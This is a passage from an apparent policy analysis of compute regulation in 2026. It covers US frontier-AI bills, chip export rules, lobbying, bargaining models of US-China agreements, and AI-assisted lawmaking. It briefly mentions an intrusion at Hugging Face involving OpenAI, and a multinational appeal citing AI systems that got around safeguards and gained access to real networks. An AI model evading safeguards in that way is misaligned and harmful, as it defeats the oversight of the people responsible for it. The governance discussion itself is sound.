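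The intrusion can't have started the backlash against local data centres, because a majority of Americans already had concerns about them in a Gallup poll released in May, two months earlier. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that polling from earlier in the year traced the objections to the environment and resources. It also reports that voters who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose data centres nearby. Distrust of AI may have led them to oppose the data centres, or the reverse.

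This matters for compute regulation because the two worries call for different remedies. A utility can ease the first by making data centres pay for their own power, and a company can build where nobody objects. Voters whose bills have stopped rising may then lose interest, as Downs would predict. But the backlash gives politicians who worry about superintelligence a large new audience. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.

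### A spy scandal tightens chip controls

Pressure to regulate chips can also come from events unrelated to a jump in capability. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has faced allegations that it helped to get restricted chips into China.

Eight days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on data centres in third countries. On 23 November it put Megaspeed and six other Asian companies on its trade blacklist. Members of both parties tried to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. One proposal would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader supported adding restrictions.

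Kingdon's theory fits this well. Several chip bills had been available for months, the scandal supplied a problem anyone could understand, and the defence bill was about to come up for a vote. The episode also suggests that the alarm that opens the agreement period needn't come from AI. But a scandal about China leads to controls aimed at China, which could make a joint agreement harder to reach.

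### The bills on the table in December

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by 4 December. The table lists the main proposals.

| Bill and sponsors | Status | Coverage | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | In committee since September | Systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | Pause until a new department sets rules; ban on superintelligence |
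| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | In committee since July | Training cost above $100 million and yearly revenue of at least $500 million | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Before the House; Trahan has a revised version | Frontier developers | Incident reports, audits, emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | New in the Senate | Advanced models | Licence before release |
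| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Government testers inside companies; limits on pace |

The Sanders-Casar bill is the only one of the five known to rest on a compute threshold. The threshold is 10^25, the level at which the EU requires developers to notify regulators, but under the bill developers above it would have to stop. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that wasn't already out, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The department would also pursue international agreements to ban superintelligence.

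The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold once a year, which may not be often enough if training methods improve tenfold in that time. The pause also has no fixed end, so a president who was slow to fill the department's posts could prolong it for years. That may lead some lawmakers to support the bill and others to reject it. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants a binding deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

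Under the Kill Switch Act, companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. Ignoring an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. The cost test is effectively a compute threshold. If an hour on an H100 costs $2.50, $100 million buys 40 million hours, or about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, which is close to California's threshold. The revenue test would exempt a company that trained a huge model and kept it for its own research, which is where an automated research loop would begin.

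The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also stop states from imposing their own audit and incident-reporting requirements. Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, now wants to keep stricter state laws and add audits of AI systems that help to build new ones. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, hasn't agreed to the changes.

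In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act stronger than the other two bills they compare, MONITOR and FRONTIER. The act would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve, or limit the inputs to their development. Compute is one of those inputs, so officials could cap it without a further law. They could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

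Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, although emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once. If Trump signed it in January 2027, the main rules would begin in July 2028. Over those 18 months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold if methods improved 3x a year, and about thirtyfold if they improved 10x a year.

The bills have become stricter and more detailed since the summer. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three overrides stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift. Advances in AI probably contributed, but mainly among people who were already worried. In late November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving, days after an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Common Dreams reports that politicians including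 Bernie Sanders and Yassamin Ansari, both early sponsors of the ban, responded by calling for a pause.

Time is also short for procedural reasons. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to start again. Lieu hopes to pass his before that. Democrats haven't agreed on whether to set up a special committee on AI, partly because the incoming heads of existing committees don't want to lose control of the subject. The dispute fits Baumgartner and Jones's account, because a new committee would give critics of the industry another place to act and the existing ones have reasons to prevent it.

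### Money, markets and the veto

Faster progress also strengthens the opponents of regulation. As AI companies earn more, they can spend more on lobbying and elections, and more jobs, pensions and tax revenue depend on them. If the companies' influence grew faster than public alarm, better AI would delay the start of the agreement period.

In the 2026 elections, money from the technology industry went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a funding network whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million to promote light regulation. Public First, with support from Anthropic and its founder Amodei, spent over $63 million on candidates who want stricter rules. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but NDTV Profit points out that many of Leading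 the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

Spending did not reliably predict results. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, largely to support Republicans, who lost both houses. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in June even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, compared with the $8 million Leading the Future spent against him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the pro-industry groups were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

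Companies had more success out of public view, where they helped cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30 while the order was still a draft. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on technical questions that few people follow, but loses that advantage once an issue becomes prominent. Compute thresholds, exemptions and inspection rules are technical questions of this kind, so companies that can't prevent a law in 2027 may still be able to weaken its details, especially if public attention has faded by the time officials write the rules.

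Dependence on the industry's success may be a stronger obstacle to regulation than campaign money. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value within days. Trump and his vice-president then pressed the board to take him back, which it did on 23 November. AP reports that Trump sees AI as driving the stock market. A cap on training would threaten share prices far more than one executive's departure, and a president would lose more by agreeing to one as more of the economy comes to depend on AI.

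The president's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. To override a veto, Democrats would need two-thirds of each house, which means winning over up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, which would require four Republicans. Some Republicans have proposed slowing AI down, but getting 11 Republican senators to override a veto would be much harder.

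A deal is still possible. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats could fit their proposals to the framework the White House published in March, which covers child protection, electricity costs and intellectual property. Such a law might pass, but it could leave out frontier models. Irreplaceable, a new campaign group modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants to halt frontier development first, to give Congress enough time to write good laws.

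States can act without the president. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and California's AI law was enacted a year ago. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the way California carries out its law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the US and abroad. But a state can't sign a treaty with China, so whether the US agrees to an international limit on compute in time depends on the president, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. He has changed course on AI oversight before, most clearly in June, so a worse incident than the one at Hugging Face might persuade him to support a limit. Without such an incident, governments that wanted a binding agreement would probably have to wait two years, and faster AI progress during the wait would only reduce the time they had left.

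## Does faster progress make rival states more or less willing to agree?

An American president who came to support a limit on compute would still need China's consent. Bargaining theory suggests that faster AI progress makes rivals less willing to agree when it shifts power from one to the other, and more willing when it makes the race more dangerous for both. In 2026 the US and China agreed to talk about AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military actions, but neither offered to slow AI development.

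### Why a state might refuse a good deal

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why two states may fight even though a settlement would leave both better off. If one state is quickly growing stronger, the other expects worse terms later. The rising state can promise to stay generous, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

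The same reasoning applies to an AI race. Suppose two states would share benefits worth 100 if they agreed to limits, but a race would give the winner only 80 and the loser nothing, because racing wastes money and causes accidents. Each state has an even chance of winning today, so the declining state can expect 40 by racing now. If its rival's chance will rise to 85 percent, the rival will later refuse anything less than 68 (85 percent of 80), which leaves the declining state at most 32. The declining state does better by racing at once, although the two states together lose 20. If the rival's chance will rise only to 70 percent, the rival will insist on at least 56, which leaves up to 44 for the declining state, and a deal can survive.

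The breaking point in this example is 75 percent. In general, a deal can survive only if

rise in the rival's odds ≤ (value of agreement − value of race) / value of race

which here is 20/80, or 25 percentage points. The speed of progress doesn't appear in this condition. If both states improve equally fast, their odds stay the same and the problem never arises. Faster progress causes trouble when one state gains more from it, for example because it has more chips to run automated researchers on.

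The rising state could try to compensate the declining state in advance. At 85 percent the declining state is 8 short, and the rising state could hand over 8 today and still end up with 60, more than the 40 it can expect from an immediate race. But it would have to hand over something it couldn't take back later, and do so before the balance shifted. A faster shift leaves less time for that, and the obvious concessions, such as chips or technology, would help the declining state catch up.

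All this assumes that a deal cannot bind a state that later becomes the stronger party. An effective cap on training would weaken that assumption, because the rising state couldn't build the models that would have made it stronger. The danger would then be greatest in the period between signing and working inspections, which past arms treaties suggest could last from a month to several years. It would also persist if either state kept stockpiling chips or improving its methods under the cap.

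The example also assumes that the declining state can stop its rival from growing stronger. An invasion can do that, but a crash AI research programme can't. If the rival's odds will reach 85 percent whatever the declining state does, the declining state can expect only 12 from a race and should accept any deal worth more than that. A widening gap should therefore make a state more willing to agree, unless it can still sabotage data centres or steal models, in which case the gap makes it less willing.

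It isn't clear which of the two countries is declining. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US was obviously ahead and that China was probably many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) cites a Stanford index in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in user ratings in March. Both can be true, since Bessent's estimate is about chips and the index is about finished models. But if both governments were optimistic enough to expect their own odds to reach 70 percent, each would insist on at least 56 of the 100 to be divided, and no deal would be possible even if power never shifted.

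### Easier to sign, harder to keep

Faster progress also shortens the period over which an agreement would matter. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that a longer period makes an agreement harder to reach but easier to enforce. States are more likely to hold out for better terms if they would enjoy them for many years. They are also less likely to cheat, because they would lose many years of cooperation.

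Suppose a state is bargaining over an agreement worth 10 a year to it, and could get terms worth 12 a year by refusing to sign for one year. If the agreement would matter for ten years, signing now brings 100 and holding out brings 108, so the state holds out. If it would matter for only four years, signing now brings 40 and holding out brings 36, so the state signs. The two choices are worth the same at six years.

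Gan's illustrative payoffs (2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating unnoticed and 1.0 for an open race) can show the effect on enforcement. Suppose a state receives one of these payoffs in each round, its rival discovers any cheating after one round, and the two then race in every later round. Compared with cooperating, a state that cheats gains 0.7 in the first round and loses 1.5 in each later one. It has no incentive to cheat as long as the chance of a further round is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. If discovery takes a year and both states think there is a 70 percent chance that somebody will win the race outright within that year, the chance of another round is only 30 percent, which is too low to sustain the agreement.

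Faster detection would make the agreement workable again. If inspectors needed a month instead of a year to detect a violation, the same yearly risk would leave about a 90 percent chance of another round. Governments that expect rapid progress should therefore sign quickly, but they also need faster inspections. Without faster inspections, they can rely only on promises that neither side gains much by breaking.

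### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike each other.

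If every team knows the others' abilities, a leader that is ahead by *d* chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety far enough to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. Doubling the lead reduces the risk to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues also find that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities.

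The model's payoffs show what a treaty could be worth, although the model doesn't include one. With the smaller lead, the expected payoff from the race is 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for the follower. If both could be sure of full safety, these would rise to 1 and 0.5. Both would therefore gain from an agreement they can enforce, even though the leader would still win.

A widening lead has opposite effects in the two models. In Powell's model, a declining state may attack when it sees the gap growing, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* a leader who is comfortably ahead can be careful. The effects differ because the follower in Powell's model can act before it falls behind, while the follower in the race model can only take more risks in its own work.

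### Before anyone knows who will win

Some theorists think states should agree early because they don't yet know whom the rules will favour. Oran Young's *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989) calls this ignorance a veil of uncertainty. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) applies similar reasoning to AI and argues that competitors should commit to sharing the benefits while the winner is still unknown.

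In the example with 100 to share, a state will accept an equal split if its chance of winning a race is at most 62.5 percent, because it can't expect more than 50 from racing. Above that it wants more than half, so a treaty with identical caps for both states may not satisfy it. Between 62.5 and 75 percent a deal is still possible, but only on unequal terms, which are harder to negotiate and to defend at home.

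Suppose the two states start level and one is about to open a six-month lead. Six months amounts to more capability when progress is fast. If each point of capability adds two percentage points to the leader's odds, the speeds from the earlier invented example give these results:

| Progress per year | Six-month lead | Leader's odds | Most the other state can keep | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
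| 10 points | 5 points | 60% | 52 | Equal split possible |
| 20 points | 10 points | 70% | 44 | Deal possible on unequal terms |
| 30 points | 15 points | 80% | 36 | Declining state races now |

On these numbers, faster progress makes agreement harder. But the argument for signing early assumes that uncertainty makes states cautious, when they might prefer to wait and see who is winning. It also assumes that leaders feel uncertain. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that, after Shenzhen, Trump said the US was "leading in AI by a lot". A government that believes this has little reason to accept equal limits. However, if a sudden breakthrough could come from either country, fast progress might keep the outcome uncertain for longer than the table suggests.

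### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom limit weapons, even though arming is expensive, because inspections can be dangerous. A state must open itself to inspection to prove compliance, and what inspectors learn may help its rival attack. If proving compliance requires more openness than the state can safely allow, the states reach no deal. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, whose government feared that information from UN weapons inspections would help the US target it.

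Inspecting data centres would pose a severe form of this problem, because inspectors might learn where a country's most valuable computers are, how to disable them, and which training methods give its companies their lead. The leading country has more methods to lose, while the weaker one has more to fear from sabotage. Equipment that verifies a computation without revealing its content would help both, but most of it doesn't exist yet.

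Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that a technology is hardest to control when inspectors can't easily tell military from civilian use and when it is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors must then examine a great deal, most of it secret. AI already fits this description fairly well. Faster progress would probably make the problem worse, because armies and companies would adopt better systems sooner. Frudd reports that on 30 September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. After a year or two of such expansion, inspectors checking ordinary computing could find themselves examining war plans.

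### A danger both states would share

The analysis so far assumes that one side wins the race. If both governments feared losing control of AI, they would value a race less, and bargaining would become much easier. A small increase in this shared danger would be enough to save the deal in the table's last row, which fails when a race is worth 80. If a race were worth 76, the declining state could expect 38 by racing at once, but up to 39.2 from a deal, because its rival would later insist on 60.8.

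If each state has an even chance of winning a race today, no shift in power can defeat the deal once a race is worth less than two-thirds as much as an agreement. If an agreement is worth 100 and a race is worth 66, the declining state could expect 33 by racing now. A rival that was certain to win later would insist on 66 of the 100, leaving the declining state up to 34. A one-in-three chance that the race ends in disaster for everyone would reduce its value to about two-thirds that of an agreement, if racing caused no other losses. Many people who want a halt believe the risk is at least that high.

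Both states have to share the fear for it to help them agree, though. Suppose the declining state thinks a race would be worth 60, but its rival values it at 95 and expects an 85 percent chance of winning. The rival will insist on about 81 out of 100, leaving 19. The declining state expects 30 from racing immediately, so it would race despite its fear. An incident that alarms only one government may therefore do little for an agreement, which is a reason for governments to share evidence about dangerous systems even while competing over everything else.

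This is probably the most important disagreement about speed. Faster progress should make agreement harder if its main effect is to shift power between Washington and Beijing, but easier if it mainly raises the risk for both and the two governments see that risk in time. The theory can't show which effect is larger. The diplomacy of 2026 gives some evidence, though it covers only a few months.

### A hotline without a rulebook

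Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the Washington summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call super intelligence. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's statement confirmed both and said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

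The presidents agreed on the channel about nine weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. That is quick, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear in September which AI incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The Chernobyl notification convention, by contrast, specified which accidents governments had to report and what information to send. The presidents were expected to settle details in Shenzhen, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

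The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI during their eighth round of trade consultations, Global Times reports, citing China's commerce ministry. Discussing AI in the same talks as tariffs lets negotiators trade a concession on one for a gain on the other, but a trade dispute could also interrupt talks about safety. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

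The main evidence for the Shenzhen understanding on military AI is what Bessent told CNBC the day after the meeting. In the Chinese summary, published in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The summary doesn't mention military AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

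In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding would go further if it covers every major military action, but "major" has no published definition, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a person or a program chose a target.

| Subject | What the two governments announced in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
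| AI incidents | A communication channel | A public list of incidents to report |
| Risks and benefits | A regular dialogue | Any commitment to act on the results |
| Military AI | Human involvement in major actions, by the American account | Definitions, monitoring, Chinese confirmation in the summit summary |
| Training compute | Nothing | A threshold, a register of chips, inspections |
| Pace of development | Nothing | A joint commitment to slow down |

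Everything in the middle column is easy to promise and requires no inspections. Fearon, Coe and Vaynman would expect this from rivals who can't verify much and don't trust each other. But two governments that simply didn't want limits would sign the same things just as readily.

### Chip controls three days before a summit

While the diplomats prepared for Shenzhen, the US tightened its chip controls. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule against Chinese companies that rent restricted American chips in other countries (BIS, 2026). The rule includes the licences described earlier for chips shipped to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. It was announced on 16 November and took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the day Trump and Xi met.

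The more novel part of the rule applies worldwide. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or other listed countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. If linked data centres share the work, their capacity is added together. The owner of chips already installed abroad also needs permission before starting to use them this way, and suppliers must keep records of how data centres check their customers. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

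The Vanguard USA puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, while Voice of America gives 330 advanced Nvidia chips. Both could be right if the smaller figure refers to newer chips that are more than twice as powerful. On the assumptions used earlier for hidden clusters, 750 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in 16 days and 10^25 FLOP in about five months, but would need more than four years for 10^26. The rule is therefore meant to keep Chinese companies away from the frontier, and it would leave them far more compute than a global cap could allow.

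The rule also breaks with earlier American policy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS used to advise that export controls didn't cover selling computing capacity as a service, and that it had supported a bill to give itself the power to control such sales. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, but it hasn't become law. That may leave the rule open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split inside the government, because the announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule.

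Policy had moved the other way in January, when the Commerce Department said it would consider licences for certain advanced chips for China case by case, Global Times reports. Chinese companies have since ordered few of the H200s they are allowed to buy, Bessent said, as China tries to build its own supply. If that continues, China will need American chips less, which will make them less useful to offer in exchange for limits.

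On 17 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the rule stretched the idea of national security too far and broke understandings between the two countries, Voice of America reports. He may have been exaggerating, but the complaint bears on Powell's assumption. A Chinese official who doubts that American promises last can now cite a restriction that came less than two months after a friendly summit. An American official would reply that Chinese companies had been getting round the old restrictions all along.

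The dispute didn't stop the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese trade expert quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) urged the two sides to manage their differences over the rule and the US to take concrete steps. So the two governments can evidently compete over chips and still make modest safety promises. A compute cap would be harder to agree on, because China might refuse to freeze a balance that American controls helped create.

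The controls could make a later agreement easier in one respect, because they push data centres to record who uses their chips. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require its data centres to disclose chip imports and power use. A treaty register would need much the same information. But China is unlikely to accept records compiled to enforce American export law as neutral evidence.

### Does either government want to slow down?

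Daily Sabah reports that Trump has repeatedly rejected far-reaching international governance of AI, warning that it could hold the US back in its race with China. In Shenzhen, a few hours before he met Xi, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the US would not allow any "globalist regulation" to control or stifle AI, though he added that AI had "some bad elements" to manage.

Trump's tone changed somewhat after the meeting. Frudd reports him saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if the regulations destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". His positions before and after the meeting are compatible if he objects to international bodies but is willing to make a private deal with Xi. His condition would still rule out most versions of a training cap, because a cap would hit the American companies that lead the field.

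Xi has said more about controlling AI. Over the summer he called for laws, technological monitoring, and systems for early warning and emergency response, according to Daily Sabah. These could support an agreement on incidents or safety tests. But neither his remarks nor the Chinese summary of the Shenzhen meeting proposed slower development or a limit on compute. The American policy of staying ahead has also given him no obvious reason to make the first offer.

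Powell's theory therefore explains only part of the situation in 2026. In his model, both states want a deal, but fear of later betrayal (the commitment problem) prevents it. The US has said openly that it prefers to win. China's preference is harder to judge, because it might keep quiet even if it wanted limits, if it expected the US to refuse. The commitment problem would become the main obstacle only after the US changed its mind, and by then a faster race might have made the problem worse.

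### Smaller powers ask for an agency

Governments with few advanced chips of their own have been more willing to call for international control. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission, and include the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. They want mandatory testing before companies deploy frontier models, shared reports of serious incidents, and a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

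This appeal is more clearly linked to AI progress than the US-China channel. Its text refers to AI systems that had recently got around safeguards and gained access to real networks. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said warnings from people at AI companies had also prompted the appeal, and he compared the proposed institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Faster progress seems to have made these governments more willing to agree. They were also giving up less than the US or China would, since few of them have a company near the frontier.

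The appeal is not binding and creates no agency. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal doesn't specify which thresholds would trigger a meeting, and that the US, China, Britain and France had not signed it at its launch. If states first met when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, they would start negotiating at about the time Barnett expects limits to become hardest to apply, whereas a lower threshold would give them more time.

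UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the proposal the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to the General Assembly a day later. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at the Shenzhen summit that it was "past time" for international frameworks. Trump's remark about globalist regulation came the next day.

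Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He would rather have the EU and the US enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer intrusion, with prison for executives and fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. His objection is strong against a proposal to build an agency from nothing, and governments could enforce existing laws while they negotiate. But enforcement wouldn't restrain a Chinese developer with no business in Europe or America, and it would punish harm after the fact without setting any cap.

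Smaller powers have some leverage. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license AI companies and bar any that fail basic safety requirements from its market. The EU could make exclusion costly for an American company, but Moldova couldn't do so alone. Countries that host large data centres could also demand to know what the chips are being used for.

Governments that depend on American technology have good reason to want international rules that bind Washington too, but their dependence makes it hard for them to press for such rules. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the ten members of the San Francisco Declaration on secure supply chains. All three also signed the September appeal. Singapore signed the declaration on 15 November, and a day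 later the US announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips there.

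## Could AI speed up or disrupt lawmaking and negotiation?

AI progress could end the period in which governments can agree on compute regulation, but it could also help them use that time better. AI can already draft a regulation in minutes, and it might help diplomats find compromises or inspectors check data centres. But the speed of much of the process depends on people, votes and hardware, and AI also gives governments more text to read and more skilful lobbying to resist.

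*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. It estimates that AI's total research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 percent. To illustrate the effect on decisions, it replays the last century at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

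People can't think, learn or talk ten times faster, and elections would still be held on the same dates, so faster AI progress wouldn't just make the same events happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Better AI might make up for some of the lost time, so MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems can wait for it. A problem can't wait if it arises before AI can help, if the chance to solve it disappears before then, or if early work affects who gets AI's help and when. A compute agreement can't wait, because rivals have to sign it while limits still work. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that even superintelligence would dramatically speed up treaty negotiations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to stop development before AI can automate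 AI research, so its supporters would have to negotiate it using AI not much better than today's.

### Half of thirty months

If AI speeds up a share *p* of a process by a factor of *s*, the new length is

old length × (1 − p + p/s)

If AI makes half of a 30-month process ten times faster, that half shrinks from 15 months to 1.5, and the whole process takes 16.5 months. Making the same half a hundred times faster saves only about six more weeks.

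In the invented example from earlier, governments that needed 30 months could agree in time only if AI progressed by between 6 and 12 points a year. If they needed 16.5 months, that range would widen to between about 4.1 and 21.8 points. At 30 points a year they would still fail, because the agreement period would last 12 months and the half of the work that AI can't speed up would take 15.

The table divides the 30 months into steps. The lengths are invented.

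| Step | Months | Possible help from AI | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 4 | Summaries, forecasts | Officials must understand and accept the results |
| Drafting | 3 | First drafts, comparison of texts | Legal checks |
| Bargaining | 8 | Preparation, search for compromises | Leaders must give something up |
| Ratification | 6 | Explanations for legislators | Votes and elections |
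| Building verification | 9 | Design of devices, analysis of records | Manufacture, installation, site visits |
| Enforcement | Continuous | Detection of suspicious activity | Leaders must decide to punish a violator |

The first three steps make up half of the process, and the total is 16.5 months only if AI makes all three, including bargaining, ten times faster. If AI speeds up only analysis and drafting, the total is 23.7 months. Without any AI, governments could cut the total to 21 months by starting to build verification when they start to bargain.

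### Forecasts and first drafts

Officials deciding whether to negotiate need forecasts, such as how a rival would respond to an offer. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores people and AI models on the squared error of the probabilities they give for future events, so a lower score is better. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It projected that AI would catch up around November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. A good score would still be weak evidence of skill at forecasting a compute treaty, because nobody has negotiated one and no forecaster has a record on the question.

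AI saves the most time in drafting. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write safety rules with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and he wanted rules to go from idea to White House review in 30 days. Complex rules can otherwise take months or years to write. At a demonstration for staff, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would become law. The department had lost more than 100 lawyers since Trump returned to office, which left fewer people to catch such mistakes.

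Agencies may lose the time AI saves them to court challenges. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials warn judges could overturn rules because AI helped write them. Challengers would first have to identify those rules, which is difficult because agencies don't disclose them and AI-written text can go undetected, as the legal scholar Bridget Dooling points out in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). A compute rule would have wealthy opponents with good reason to look for evidence that AI helped write it.

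Congress has had trouble with AI drafts too. Staff and lobbyists now ask ChatGPT or Claude to write bills, and lawyers in the House drafting office have to correct them. That can take longer than writing the bill from scratch, according to The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*, which summarises a Politico report. For example, a draft might define "state" as one of the 50 states, excluding Washington, D.C., and tribal nations from a programme. A similarly small error in defining a training run in a compute law could exempt a whole class of models.

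The House office already had little time to spare. In the previous Congress, its 61 lawyers prepared more than 30,000 bills, or about one per lawyer every working day. Requests in the first 60 days of the current Congress were 72 percent higher than two years earlier, but that was in early 2025, and AI may explain little of the increase. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* adds that staff who leave the drafting to AI no longer learn the subject as deeply. They may then be less able to defend a bill or judge which parts they can trade away.

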